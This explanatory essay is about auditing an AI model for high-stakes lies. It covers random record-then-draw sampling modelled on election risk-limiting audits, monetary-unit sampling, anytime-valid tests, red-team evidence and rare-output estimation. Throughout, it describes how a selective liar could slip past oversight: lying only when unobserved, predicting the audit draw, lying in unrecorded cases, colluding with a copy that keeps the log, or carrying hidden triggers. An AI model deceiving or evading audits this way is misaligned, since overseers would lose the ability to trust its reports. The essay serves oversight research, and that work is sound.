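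Finally, a result of "no significant difference" means little if one of the groups is small. If the model believed that 40 cases were real and lied in none of them, the upper bound on its rate of lying in such cases is about 7%. Adding thousands of tests without a lie to the other group would not lower that bound.

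## Sampling designs that hold against a selective liar

An assistant can recognise a staged case and behave well in it. The auditor can avoid this problem by letting the assistant work all year and then choosing at random which of its 1,000 high-stakes statements to check. By then the assistant has already lied or told the truth in each one, so it can't behave differently in the ones she picks. The bound she gets needs no assumption about when or why the assistant lies.

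### Record first, draw afterwards

The procedure has four steps:

1. During the year, a system that the assistant can't edit records every high-stakes statement, together with the evidence the assistant had when it made the statement.
2. At the end of the year, the owner closes the list and numbers the statements.
3. The auditor generates random numbers and picks the statements that match them.
4. She compares each of those statements with the recorded evidence.

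Suppose *K* of the *N* statements on the list are lies, and she checks *n* different ones. Her first draw misses the lies with probability (*N* − *K*)/*N*. If it does, one honest statement has left the pool, so her second draw misses them with probability (*N* − *K* − 1)/(*N* − 1), and so on. The chance that all *n* checks come out clean is

(*N* − *K*)/*N* × (*N* − *K* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × … × (*N* − *K* − *n* + 1)/(*N* − *n* + 1)

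If 10 of 1,000 statements are lies, a random sample of 258 has just under a 5% chance of missing all of them. A checker who finds no lies in such a sample can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the 1,000 statements were lies.

| To show with 95% confidence that the 1,000 cases held | Clean checks needed | Hours at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| fewer than 100 lies | 29 | 2.4 |
| fewer than 50 lies | 57 | 4.8 |
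| fewer than 10 lies | 258 | 21.5 |
| fewer than 5 lies | 450 | 37.5 |
| fewer than 2 lies | 777 | 65 |
| no lies | 950 | 79 |

The formula depends on the number of lies, not on where they are, so it holds even if the assistant lied only about the largest payments and only while the owner was on holiday.

The ordinary formula requires 299 checks for a 1% bound, but 258 are enough here because the list is finite and each clean check leaves fewer unchecked entries that could be lies. Ruling out the last few lies takes many more checks. For a single lie, the chance of missing it reduces to 1 − *n*/*N*, so the chance of catching it equals the share of the list that she checks. She needs 950 checks for a 95% chance of catching it, and with 258 she would miss it about three times out of four.

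### What the record, the draw and the check must be like

An auditor can only sample statements that are on the list. If the assistant tells 20 high-stakes lies that nobody records, the auditor could check all 1,000 statements on the list and find nothing wrong. The same happens if the lies are recorded but a classifier labels them as ordinary, so the assistant shouldn't label its own statements.

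Election officials have the same problem with missing ballots. Lindeman and Stark (2012), in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*, advise auditors to compare the number of ballots in the *manifest*, a list of where every ballot is stored, with the total in the results. They warn that the audit "might be mere theater" unless officials can also show that nobody has altered, added or lost ballots.

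The record must also be independent of the speaker. A paper ballot is good evidence about a voting machine because the voter marked it. A printout the voter never looked at is worse evidence because it may only repeat the machine's mistake. For the assistant, the independent record would be a backup server's own log, not the assistant's summary of it.

The assistant must also be unable to predict or influence the draw. If the auditor chose her 258 case numbers in January and the assistant could read the server where she stored them, it could lie in the other 742 cases without being caught. Lindeman and Stark recommend rolling dice in public to produce a *seed*, a starting number from which a published program calculates the whole sample. Anyone who knows the seed can repeat the calculation. If several people each supply some of the digits, one honest participant is enough to prevent rigging.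 Lindeman and Stark advise against letting officials pick ballots "arbitrarily", and against proprietary software such as Excel, because observers can't verify that every ballot had the same chance of being picked.

Finally, the check has to detect a lie when the auditor samples one. If it catches 84% of lies, as OpenAI estimated for its GPT-5 monitor, the auditor needs about 310 clean checks instead of 258 to show that there were fewer than 10 lies. If there is only one lie, she can't reach a 95% chance of catching it, because even checking every statement would catch it only 84% of the time.

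A random draw prevents the assistant from hiding a lie among the unchecked cases, but its motive still matters because it can choose lies that the check won't expose. The auditor therefore needs to know how well her check works on the lies a selective liar would pick.

### Election audits

Officials in several American states use this design after elections. In a *risk-limiting audit*, people examine randomly chosen paper ballots until they have strong evidence that a full hand count would produce the same winner. If that evidence doesn't appear, they count every ballot. The *risk limit* is the largest chance that the audit stops before a full count when the reported winner lost. Lindeman and Stark say this limit holds whatever made the reported result wrong, including deliberate fraud.

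The order of events in Colorado follows the four steps closely. Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024) sets this timetable for counties whose machines can export a record of how they read each ballot:

1. At least 32 days before the election, the state publishes the risk limit, which can't exceed 5% for a statewide contest.
2. On the tenth day after the election, each county uploads its ballot manifest and the machine's record of every ballot. It also uploads a *hash* of each file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file.
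3. On the thirteenth day, members of the public take turns rolling a ten-sided die at an open meeting to produce a seed of at least 20 digits.
4. Audit boards nominated by the major parties retrieve the chosen ballots and report the votes on them, which the state compares with the machine's record.
5. The state draws more ballots until the audit meets the risk limit or ends in a full hand count.

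Nobody rolls the die until the machines have recorded an interpretation of every ballot. A program that switched votes three days earlier could not have predicted which ballots the audit would check and left those votes unchanged.

These audits need few ballots. For a comparison of individual ballots at a 10% risk limit, Lindeman and Stark give a minimum sample of 4.8/*m* if no errors turn up, where *m* is the winner's margin divided by the number of ballots cast. Suppose the winner leads by 500 votes out of 10,000 ballots, so *m* is 5% and the minimum is 96. Each vote that a machine moves from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two, so the machine must have moved at least 250 votes, or 2.5%, for the result to be wrong. The chance that 96 random ballots would miss all 250 of those votes is 0.975^96, or about 9%.

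In 2011, auditors in Merced, California, confirmed the results of a mayoral contest and a council contest by examining 198 of 7,120 ballots. Boulder County's *Official Results for 2026 Statewide Primary Election Posted following successful Risk-Limiting Audit* (2026) reports that auditors examined 289 of about 100,000 ballots and found no discrepancies. Texas began its first statewide audit of this kind in November 2026. Houston Public Media's *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election* (2026) reports that the winner's margin was nearly 1.2 million out of about 10 million ballots. By Lindeman and Stark's formula, an audit could confirm a margin that wide by examining 40 ballots.

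The owner can't expect such small samples to be enough. An election audit tests whether errors are numerous enough to change the winner, so a few misread ballots rarely matter, whereas each high-stakes lie does serious harm by itself. Forty clean checks could confirm the winner in Texas, but among the owner's 1,000 cases they would show only that fewer than about 7% were lies.

Colorado has run these audits in every statewide election since 2017, and according to the Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025), they have never found a discrepancy caused by a voting system malfunction. The state still draws a new sample for each election, so the audit can also catch machine tampering that happens for the first time that year.

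### Sampling by the money at stake

Giving every case the same chance of selection is inefficient if some lies would do far more harm than others. Financial auditors often use *monetary-unit sampling*, which samples dollars instead of transactions, so larger transactions are more likely to be selected. The US Government Accountability Office's *Financial Audit Manual Volume 1* (2026), which guides audits of federal agencies, includes worked documentation for this method.

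In monetary unit sampling, every dollar is a sampling unit, so a $40 transaction contains 40 of them. In an example from Dummies' *How Does Monetary Unit Sampling Work?* (2016), an auditor wants 96 units from accounts worth $300,000, which gives an interval of $300,000/96 = $3,125. She lists the accounts in order, picks a random starting dollar within the first $3,125, and takes every 3,125th dollar after it. She then checks the whole of each transaction that contains a selected dollar.

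Suppose the $300,000 consists of 1,000 payments that the assistant reported as correct, 20 of them much larger than the rest:

| Payment | Number | Chance of a check if she draws 96 payments | Chance of a check if she draws 96 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 980 | 9.6% | 3.2% |
| $10,100 | 20 | 9.6% | 100% |

The larger payments exceed the interval, so each must contain at least one of the chosen dollars. Some payments contain several of these dollars, so she checks only about 51 payments. If none of the 96 dollars belongs to a false report, then by the rule of three, false reports cover at most about 3% of the money, or $9,400.

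A selective liar gains little by splitting a large false payment into small ones. If the assistant replaced one payment of $10,100 with 101 payments of $100 scattered through the list, a check would miss all of them only about 4% of the time.

The method works poorly when the lie is in the recorded amount. A $50,000 payment that the assistant records as $50 is only as likely to be drawn as a real $50 payment, and a false report that no payment was due can't be drawn at all. HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling*, a guide to auditing software, recommends the method for accounts that are more likely to overstate amounts than to understate them and that contain no zero-dollar items. The owner could apply the same idea to other kinds of harm, for example by drawing statements about steam lines in proportion to the number of people working nearby, as long as that number comes from someone other than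 the assistant.

*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, a 2023 preprint, combines sampling of this kind with the election auditors' risk limit.

Auditing standards treat fraud as harder to find than error. International Standard on Auditing 240 requires auditors to obtain "reasonable assurance" that the accounts as a whole contain no material misstatement due to fraud, according to the *ISA 240 Revised Fraud Fact Sheet* (2025) from the IAASB, which writes the standard. This is a demanding requirement, but not a guarantee. *Fraud Risk in the Financial Statement Audit*, by the accounting firm Crowe, explains that auditors are more likely to miss a material misstatement caused by fraud than one caused by error, because people may have concealed it or colluded.

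Concealment and collusion can make the record, or the check on it, unreliable. A forged invoice is as likely to enter a random sample as a genuine one, but an auditor who draws it may see nothing wrong. Asking the customer won't expose the forgery if the customer helped with it. The assistant could similarly collude with a second copy of the same model that keeps the log or grades the answers.

Auditors also pick some items because they look suspicious. IAASA's *Exposure Draft* (2026), the Irish regulator's proposed version of the standard, has one appendix on fraud risk factors and another on choosing which accounting entries to test. Lindeman and Stark allow election auditors to add targeted ballots to the random ones. Such checks may well find a lie that a random draw would miss. But if they find no lies, the auditor can't count them towards her 258, because the formula assumes that every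 statement had the same chance of selection.

### From past statements to future ones

The bound covers only this year's 1,000 cases. Expecting the auditor to return is one reason the assistant might behave the same way next year. An assistant that stayed honest because any statement could be checked loses that reason once the checks stop or it can tell which statements they will cover.

The rate of random inspection determines *q*, the chance of detection in the earlier model of temptation. In that model, Ann had a fixed $500 cost of lying and stood to gain $100,000 from a lie with $1 million at stake. If an auditor will check a random 258 of every 1,000 statements with that much at stake and never misses a lie, *q* is 25.8%, and a penalty of about $386,000 is enough to keep her honest. If the auditor instead draws 3,000 statements at random from all 10 million, *q* is 0.03%, and the penalty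 would have to be over $330 million, so sampling from all statements would do almost nothing to deter her.

Inspection can deter people in practice. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports a field experiment on over 40,000 income tax filers in Denmark. Tax officials thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The next year, the researchers sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen filers in both groups. Both the earlier audits and the letters raised self-reported income. Neither affected the income that employers, banks and other third parties reported to the tax authority, where evasion was already close to zero.

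The second result may be more useful to the owner. Danish filers had little opportunity to lie about a salary their employer had already reported, whatever their motives. If the backup server reports directly to the owner whether each backup finished, the assistant has little to gain from a false report, and the owner can audit fewer of its statements about backups.

The first result is harder to apply to an AI system. A letter works on someone who reads it, believes it and doesn't want to pay a fine. Telling the assistant that an auditor will check a quarter of its high-stakes statements might have a similar effect, or none if it doesn't care about being retrained or withdrawn. Developers could also use the lies the audit finds to train the assistant not to lie. This doesn't require the assistant to anticipate being caught, but it might teach it to tell lies that the audit misses. So the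 owner can rely on the bound for past statements under the three conditions above, but needs separate evidence that the audit deters lying.

If the owner wants to deter lying, the assistant should know how often cases are inspected but not which ones will be. The sample also has to include recently checked areas, because if the auditor always moved on to something new, the assistant could work out which cases won't be inspected.

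### Audits that adapt as they go

The finite-population bound assumes that the auditor fixes the number of checks in advance. In practice, she may want to look at the results every few checks, stopping early if they are good and continuing if they are unclear. Deciding when to stop this way makes an ordinary bound fail more often than its stated 5%, as in the earlier example of extended samples, and the bound is certain to fail eventually if she can keep checking indefinitely. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that someone who recalculates an ordinary significance test after each observation is certain to get a "significant" result eventually, even if there is nothing to find.

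*Anytime-valid* tests solve this problem by treating the audit as a series of bets. Suppose the auditor wants to show that the assistant lied in fewer than 1% of its high-stakes cases. She draws each case from the full list, so the same one can come up twice, and starts with an imaginary $1:

- After each clean check, she multiplies her money by 0.999/0.99, a gain of about 0.9%.
- After each lie, she multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, which leaves her with a tenth.

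These factors compare how likely each result is at a lying rate of 0.1% with how likely it is at 1%. If the true rate is 1%, the auditor's money stays the same on average, since 0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1. If the rate is higher, her money shrinks on average. By Ville's inequality, a gambler in such a game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20, no matter how she decides when to stop. If the auditor reaches $20, she can therefore stop and claim a rate below 1% with 95% confidence.

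This takes 332 checks if all are clean, compared with 299 for a fixed plan with the same kind of draw. If one check finds a lie, she needs 587 in total, compared with 473 for a plan that allowed for one lie from the start. The extra checks let her look at the results whenever she likes, without guessing beforehand how many lies she will find. Zhou and colleagues call a running total like hers an *e-process*.

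Election auditors already use the same calculation. In one of Lindeman and Stark's audits, for a candidate who reportedly won 60% of the vote, the auditor starts with a score of 1 and draws ballots at random. She multiplies the score by 1.18 for each vote for the winner and by 0.82 for each vote for someone else, and can confirm the result at a 10% risk limit once the score passes 9.9. That takes 14 ballots if all of them favour the winner, and about 120 on average if the winner's true share is 60%.

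*RiLACS* (2021) extends the approach to sampling without replacement by using *confidence sequences*, which are intervals recalculated after every ballot that have at least a 95% chance of *all* containing the true value. The auditor can stop once the interval contains only results in which the reported winner won, or keep drawing for extra assurance without exceeding the risk limit.

Zhou and colleagues let the auditor adapt both which cases she checks and how many. After finding a lie about a refund, for instance, she might focus on refunds. Checks chosen this way can't estimate an average, so the paper tests two other claims. The first is that the system has no *failure mode*, meaning no group of cases above a certain size in which it performs below a set standard. The second is that the auditor's search strategy will eventually find one. Evidence against the first claim shows that the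 system has a problem, but evidence against the second shows only that the system has passed this auditor's search.

One experiment audited a language-model system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The adaptive auditor didn't know the categories, yet it learned to concentrate on the ones where the system did badly. In simulations, an auditor who knew where the problem was could demonstrate it with 15 to 25 observations. Auditors who followed a fixed plan often passed systems with a failure mode because they rarely sampled the cases where it occurred.

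Adaptive search is therefore good for finding lies but poor for showing that there are none. A pass certifies the whole system only if the auditor's strategy would be sure to find a failure mode given enough time, and Zhou and colleagues warn against such certification when the auditor is weak. Their experiments also looked for groups that made up at least 5% of cases. The owner's high-stakes cases are 0.01% of the assistant's statements, so an auditor would have to search among those cases directly. In the same audit, she could follow leads to look for lies and use a separate random sample to bound their rate.

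### When an audit comes too late

Suppose each high-stakes lie does $1 million of harm. An auditor who finds no lies in 258 checks has shown that the year's total harm was probably no more than $9 million, since up to nine lies could remain. If she does find a lie, the harm has usually happened already. The customer has lost the money, or the repair crew has opened the steam line.

Election officials avoid this by running the audit before the result takes effect. Pennsylvania counties had to finish their audits by 19 November and certify their results by 23 November, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election* (2026). Colorado counties certified their results only after the audit, according to KUNC's *Colorado certifies November election results; nearly 2.74 million ballots cast* (2026). If either audit had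 shown that a reported winner had actually lost, officials could have corrected the result before anyone took office.

The owner could shorten the delay by auditing continuously. If the auditor decided at random after each high-stakes statement whether to check it, with a 26% chance of checking, the chance that ten lies would all escape would be 0.74^10, or just under 5%. This gives about the same protection as the year-end draw with about as many checks, but she would find a lie within hours instead of months. Faster detection would limit the damage from a series of lies, though not from the first one.

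To prevent the first lie, someone has to check the statement before anybody acts on it. A random check of 26% of cases would stop about a quarter of the lies in time. Checking all 1,000 cases would take about 83 hours a year, only four hours more than the 950 checks needed for a 95% chance of catching a single lie afterwards. If a payment can wait five minutes, or a fitter can read the gauge before the crew opens the line, the owner has little reason to rely on a sample. Checking first isn't possible when the listener has to act at once, as when a paramedic asks the assistant whether a patient is allergic to a drug.

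## Estimating lies too rare to turn up in a sample

When a paramedic has to act on the assistant's answer at once, nobody can check it first, so the owner needs to estimate how likely the answer is to be a lie. If such lies are very rare, no sample of practical size will contain one. Researchers have developed ways to estimate the probability of rare behaviour by searching for it or by measuring how close a model comes to it. So far they have tested these methods mostly on outputs other than lies.

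### How far a clean sample can move the odds

Suppose the owner wants to know whether the assistant lies in 1 statement out of 1,000 or in only 1 out of 2,000. An honest statement is slightly more likely to come from the assistant with the lower rate, so *n* honest statements multiply the odds of the higher rate by

[(1 − 0.001)/(1 − 0.0005)]^*n*

For *n* = 520, the factor is 0.77, so someone who began with even odds would still give the higher rate a 44% chance. For the auditor's 3,000 clean statements, the factor is 0.22, which leaves an 18% chance.

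The figure for 520 trials, the size of a widely used set of harmful prompts, comes from *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a July 2026 preprint by Bandana Kaur. Kaur defines the *evidential ceiling* as the most that a single result can shift the odds within a given testing budget. Rescoring or regrouping the same results can't raise it. For a harm rate below about 1 in 72,000, a clean result from 100,000 independent trials can't even halve the odds of that rate against a rate half as high.

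When the rates being compared are higher, a clean sample is much stronger evidence. If the choice is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, 520 clean trials divide the odds of the higher rate by about 14. A single failure in 520 trials would also favour the lower rate, though less strongly, because a model that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times. It would divide the odds by about 7. An owner who wants to know whether the assistant ever lies would still learn more from one confirmed lie than from any number of clean trials.

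Kaur works at a security company, which may have an interest in showing that skilled attacks are worth more than standard benchmarks. But her mathematics is simple, as she says, and anyone can check these factors with a calculator.

### What an unsuccessful search is worth

A *red team* searches for failures by adapting its prompts to the model's answers, which may uncover a lie that random prompts would almost never produce. If *q*₁ is the chance that the search produces an apparent lie from a dishonest system, and *q*₀ is the chance that it does so with an acceptable one, then by Bayes' rule an unsuccessful search multiplies the odds of dishonesty by

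(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)

Kaur compares the attack campaign from the earlier example, which works on 90% of bad models and 10% of acceptable ones, with a search that works on 90% and 85%:

| *q*₁ | *q*₀ | Odds of dishonesty after one unsuccessful search | After five independent ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | Divided by 9 | Divided by about 59,000 |
| 90% | 85% | Divided by 1.5 | Divided by 7.6 |

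One unsuccessful top-row search is stronger evidence than five unsuccessful bottom-row searches. It provides about as much evidence as 4,400 clean random prompts for distinguishing a lie rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000. A developer who reports only that an attack works on 90% of bad models hasn't said which row applies. The bottom row could describe a search whose judge counts honest errors as lies, because such a judge would flag nearly every model.

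Kaur also derives how much evidence a decision needs. Suppose the owner starts with a 10% suspicion, and relying on a dishonest assistant would do 1,000 times as much harm as an unnecessary delay. The owner should go ahead only if the odds of dishonesty fall from 1 to 9 to below 1 to 1,000, a reduction by a factor of more than 111. That takes three unsuccessful searches of the better kind or 12 of the worse kind, and each has to start afresh with a different operator or random seed.

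The rates in the table are illustrations. To measure *q*₁, a developer needs to run the search on a *positive control*, a model known to be dishonest. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their searches succeed on them.

Testing a search on control models that lie freely can overstate how well it detects selective liars. Suppose the search exposes 90% of those controls, but just 20% of models that lie only when they believe nobody is watching. If it also wrongly flags 10% of honest models (*q*₀ = 10%), an unsuccessful search lowers the owner's estimate of the probability that the model is a selective liar only from 10% to 9%. Repeating the search may not help much, because a model that recognises the test may behave the same way every time.

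A search can therefore catch a selective liar only if it creates a situation in which that liar would lie. The control should also be a selective liar, such as a model trained to lie only about large payments that nobody else will see.

### Forecasting from the chance of a bad answer

An auditor's check records whether a statement was a lie, but not how close the assistant came to telling one. Jones and colleagues measure that closeness and use it to forecast failures that haven't happened yet. Applied to lying, their procedure would run as follows:

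1. Draw a set of queries, perhaps 1,000, from the same source as the queries the model will receive in use.
2. For each query, estimate the *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single answer would be a lie. The auditor can sample many answers and count the lies. If the lie has a fixed wording, she can instead calculate its probability from the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive word.
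3. Convert each probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
5. Extend the line to the worst query expected in use, such as the top 1 in 10 million, and convert its score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, these values follow one of three patterns as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, under which −ln *p* for the worst query shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in the number of queries.

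Suppose that 1 query in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of producing a lie, and 1 in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance. An auditor who asked each of 1,000 queries once would probably find no lies. Between those two points, −ln *p* falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of ¾. If the same factor continues to apply, the forecast is:

| Number of queries | Chance of a lie on the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% (measured) |
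| 1,000 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1 million | 5.4% |
| 10 million | 11% |

The last row extends the measurements by a factor of 10,000, further than the roughly thousandfold extensions that Jones and colleagues tested.

The main experiments tested forecasts of how likely Claude models were to reveal information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When the forecasts used 900 queries to predict the probability for the worst query among 90,000, 86% came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

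The average error was about 50-fold, much larger than you would expect from these percentages. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. An owner could reasonably use such a forecast to decide where to look next, but a single forecast is weak grounds for trusting the assistant with a million-dollar payment.

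Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which they sampled whole answers and counted those that contained a key term. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of only about 1.5, though they extended to just 10,000 queries. When no test query had more than a 50% chance of producing the behaviour but a later one did, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time.

The method assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, and that the ten highest scores already follow the pattern of the extreme tail. With only ten points, a few unusual queries can change the line considerably.

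### Making rare answers easier to sample

Estimating small probabilities by sampling whole answers takes a lot of compute. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five models 313 harmful questions, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each question, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. After 10,000 samples per question, 74% of the questions had produced at least one harmful answer.

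To avoid so much sampling, they used *importance sampling*, which draws from a source where the event is common and then corrects for having done so. The auditor could do the same with stakes. Suppose she makes half of her checks on high-stakes statements, although these are only 1 in 10,000 of the total. Each lie she finds there counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 1/5,000 of a lie. If she makes 600 checks and finds three lies, all in high-stakes cases, her estimate of the overall lying rate is

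3 × (1/5,000)/600 = 1 in a million

This is correct for an assistant that lies in 1% of high-stakes cases and nowhere else.

Angell and colleagues apply the idea to answers instead of cases. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, and they generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling.

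They also estimated rates of hallucination and of sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. Of the behaviors tested, sycophancy is the closest to lying, but a sycophancy score alone doesn't show whether a model that agrees with a user's mistake is lying or has changed its mind.

Their results also show that rewording a question, even without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A tiny chance that the model lies about a steam line in one request is therefore weak evidence of how likely it is to lie about the same steam line when the request is worded differently.

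### Estimating what no search can find

The general problem is called *low-probability estimation*. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) define it for language models as estimating the probability that a model produces some output, given a precisely defined source of inputs, when that probability is too small to measure by random sampling.

One reason they give for wanting such estimates is *deceptive alignment*, the possibility that a model looks for clues about whether it is in training or in real use and behaves well only in training. They suggest defining a source of inputs broad enough that any possible real input could appear, then estimating whether the model would ever do something catastrophic. This works only if the definition of a catastrophe excludes anything the model could do by accident. That is difficult for lying, because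 an honest error can use exactly the same words as a lie.

Their experiments were much simpler. They estimated how often small language models, with one to four layers, would choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word) after random strings such as fragments of Python code. They measured the true probabilities, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, by running each model about 4.3 billion times. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs.

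Wu and Hilton compared two approaches. With importance sampling, they searched for inputs that made the target token more likely, as a red team might. With *activation extrapolation*, they measured the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and estimated how often that activity would be extreme enough to produce the target.

A simple version of activation extrapolation uses the gap between the target token's score and the score of the model's preferred token. If the target scores 10 points lower on average, with a standard deviation of 2, the gap has to be five standard deviations smaller than average before the target can score higher. Under a bell curve, that happens about once in 3.5 million inputs. If the standard deviation is 2.2, it happens about once in 370,000. A 10% error in the standard deviation measured on ordinary inputs can therefore change the estimate about tenfold.

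Wu and Hilton's better version separates the activity into two parts that are uncorrelated in the sample and recombines them in every possible pairing. A gas engineer might similarly estimate the risk of an explosion without having seen one. If gas leaks and sparks each occur in 1 hour out of 1,000, the two should coincide about once in a million hours. That estimate fails if one faulty appliance causes both.

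Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates in these experiments, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. But importance sampling has to find an input that produces the rare output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly reverse. No search would find an input that produces a particular code, but anyone can estimate that code's probability by treating the outputs as random. Wu and Hilton hope that methods that look inside a model can eventually estimate the probability of behaviour whose trigger nobody can find.

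### What later work changed

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied the same small models and range of probabilities. They first replaced Wu and Hilton's scoring rule, which gives an estimate of zero an infinite penalty. Because of that penalty, Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's results using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. The new rule gives zero a large but finite penalty and lets the user choose how much more to penalize an underestimate than an overestimate.

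They also introduced a method based on *splitting*. It keeps the cases that come closest to the rare event, creates variations of them, and repeats. If each round keeps a tenth of the cases, an event that takes six rounds to reach has a probability of about 1 in a million. Text is hard to vary in small steps, so they vary the model's internal activity instead.

Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it found no input that produced them. Wu and Hilton's recombination method tended to overestimate. Splitting had less bias, but its errors varied more from one token to another.

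Which method is better depends on how much underestimates matter compared with overestimates. When the two counted about equally, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombination on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, recombination did better because it erred on the high side. An owner who fears a missed lie more than a false alarm might therefore prefer recombination.

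Parulekar and Liu say their method estimates risk but does not certify safety. The method can reach patterns of internal activity that no real text would produce. Even the "true" probabilities are uncertain for the rarest tokens, because a token with a probability of 1 in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

A version of splitting also works on models that outsiders can't look inside. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used it on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to find prompts that lead to extremely long answers, and needed as few as 200 evaluations for an estimate. They generated artificial prompts from another model's vocabulary, and they warn that the results don't show how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

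Splitting needs a scale that measures how close an answer is to the rare event. Length provides one, but a lie about whether a backup finished has no intermediate stages. The auditor could use the probability of a false report as the scale, but this works only if that probability rises before the assistant starts to lie.

### Whether a selective liar is on the curve

None of these studies tested its method on lies as defined here.

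| Method | Tested on | What it needs to expose a selective liar |
|---|---|---|
| Kaur's comparison of searches | Illustrative rates only | A search that makes this kind of liar lie |
| Jones and colleagues' forecasts | Information about dangerous substances; multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere | Test queries on which it already has some tendency to lie |
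| Angell and colleagues' altered models | Harmful answers, sycophancy, hallucination | The right query, and an altered model that tells the same lies |
| Wu and Hilton's importance sampling | Single tokens from small models | An input that triggers the lie |
| Activation extrapolation, and Parulekar and Liu's splitting | Single tokens from small models | Signs of the lie in internal activity on ordinary inputs |
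| Eshra and colleagues' splitting | Very long answers, repetitive answers | Prompts that come gradually closer to the lie |

Extrapolation would work for a speaker whose temptation to lie grows smoothly with the stakes. Suppose an assistant's chance of misreporting a payment is 1 in a million at $100, 1 in 100,000 at $1,000 and 1 in 10,000 at $10,000. Extending the trend gives 1 in 100 at $1 million, so the auditor would know about the risk long before anyone lost that much. Kartik's analyst, who exaggerates slightly when the stakes are low, is this kind of speaker.

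Ann, who starts lying abruptly at $7,000, gives no such warning. A language model usually gives every possible answer at least a tiny probability, but the tiny probabilities it gives to lies on small payments may be unrelated to what it does on large ones.

The forecast also fails for Srivastava's hidden triggers. If an assistant always lies about payments over $1 million that only it records, but no test query describes such a payment, it can receive the same forecast as an assistant that never lies about them. Sampling each query 10,000 times wouldn't help, but a single answer to a query about such a payment would reveal the lie.

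Activation extrapolation could in principle do better, because it doesn't need an example of the trigger. Payment size and the number of people who can see the record both vary in ordinary cases, so a method that combined them might show what the model does when a payment is large and few people can see the record. But the methods tested so far use only activity near the model's output. If the model checks for both conditions at an earlier stage and one is missing, the activity near its output may look the same as an honest model's.

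### Replaying the high-stakes cases

The owner can avoid some of this extrapolation by measuring elicitation probabilities in the high-stakes cases themselves. The audit of recorded statements shows what the assistant said in each of this year's 1,000 cases, but not what else it might have said. If it had a 0.1% chance of lying in each case, it would tell one such lie a year on average, but there would be a 37% chance that it told none this year. Even a check of all 1,000 statements would then find no lies.

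If the auditor replays each case 100 times, she should see about 100 lies in 100,000 answers. She would need an automated checker to review that many answers, and a checker that wrongly flags 1 honest answer in 1,000 would add about 100 false flags to the real ones. Rechecking all 200 by hand at five minutes each would take her about 17 hours.

As with any replay, the result applies only if the assistant treats the cases as real, and only to the kinds of case that arose this year.
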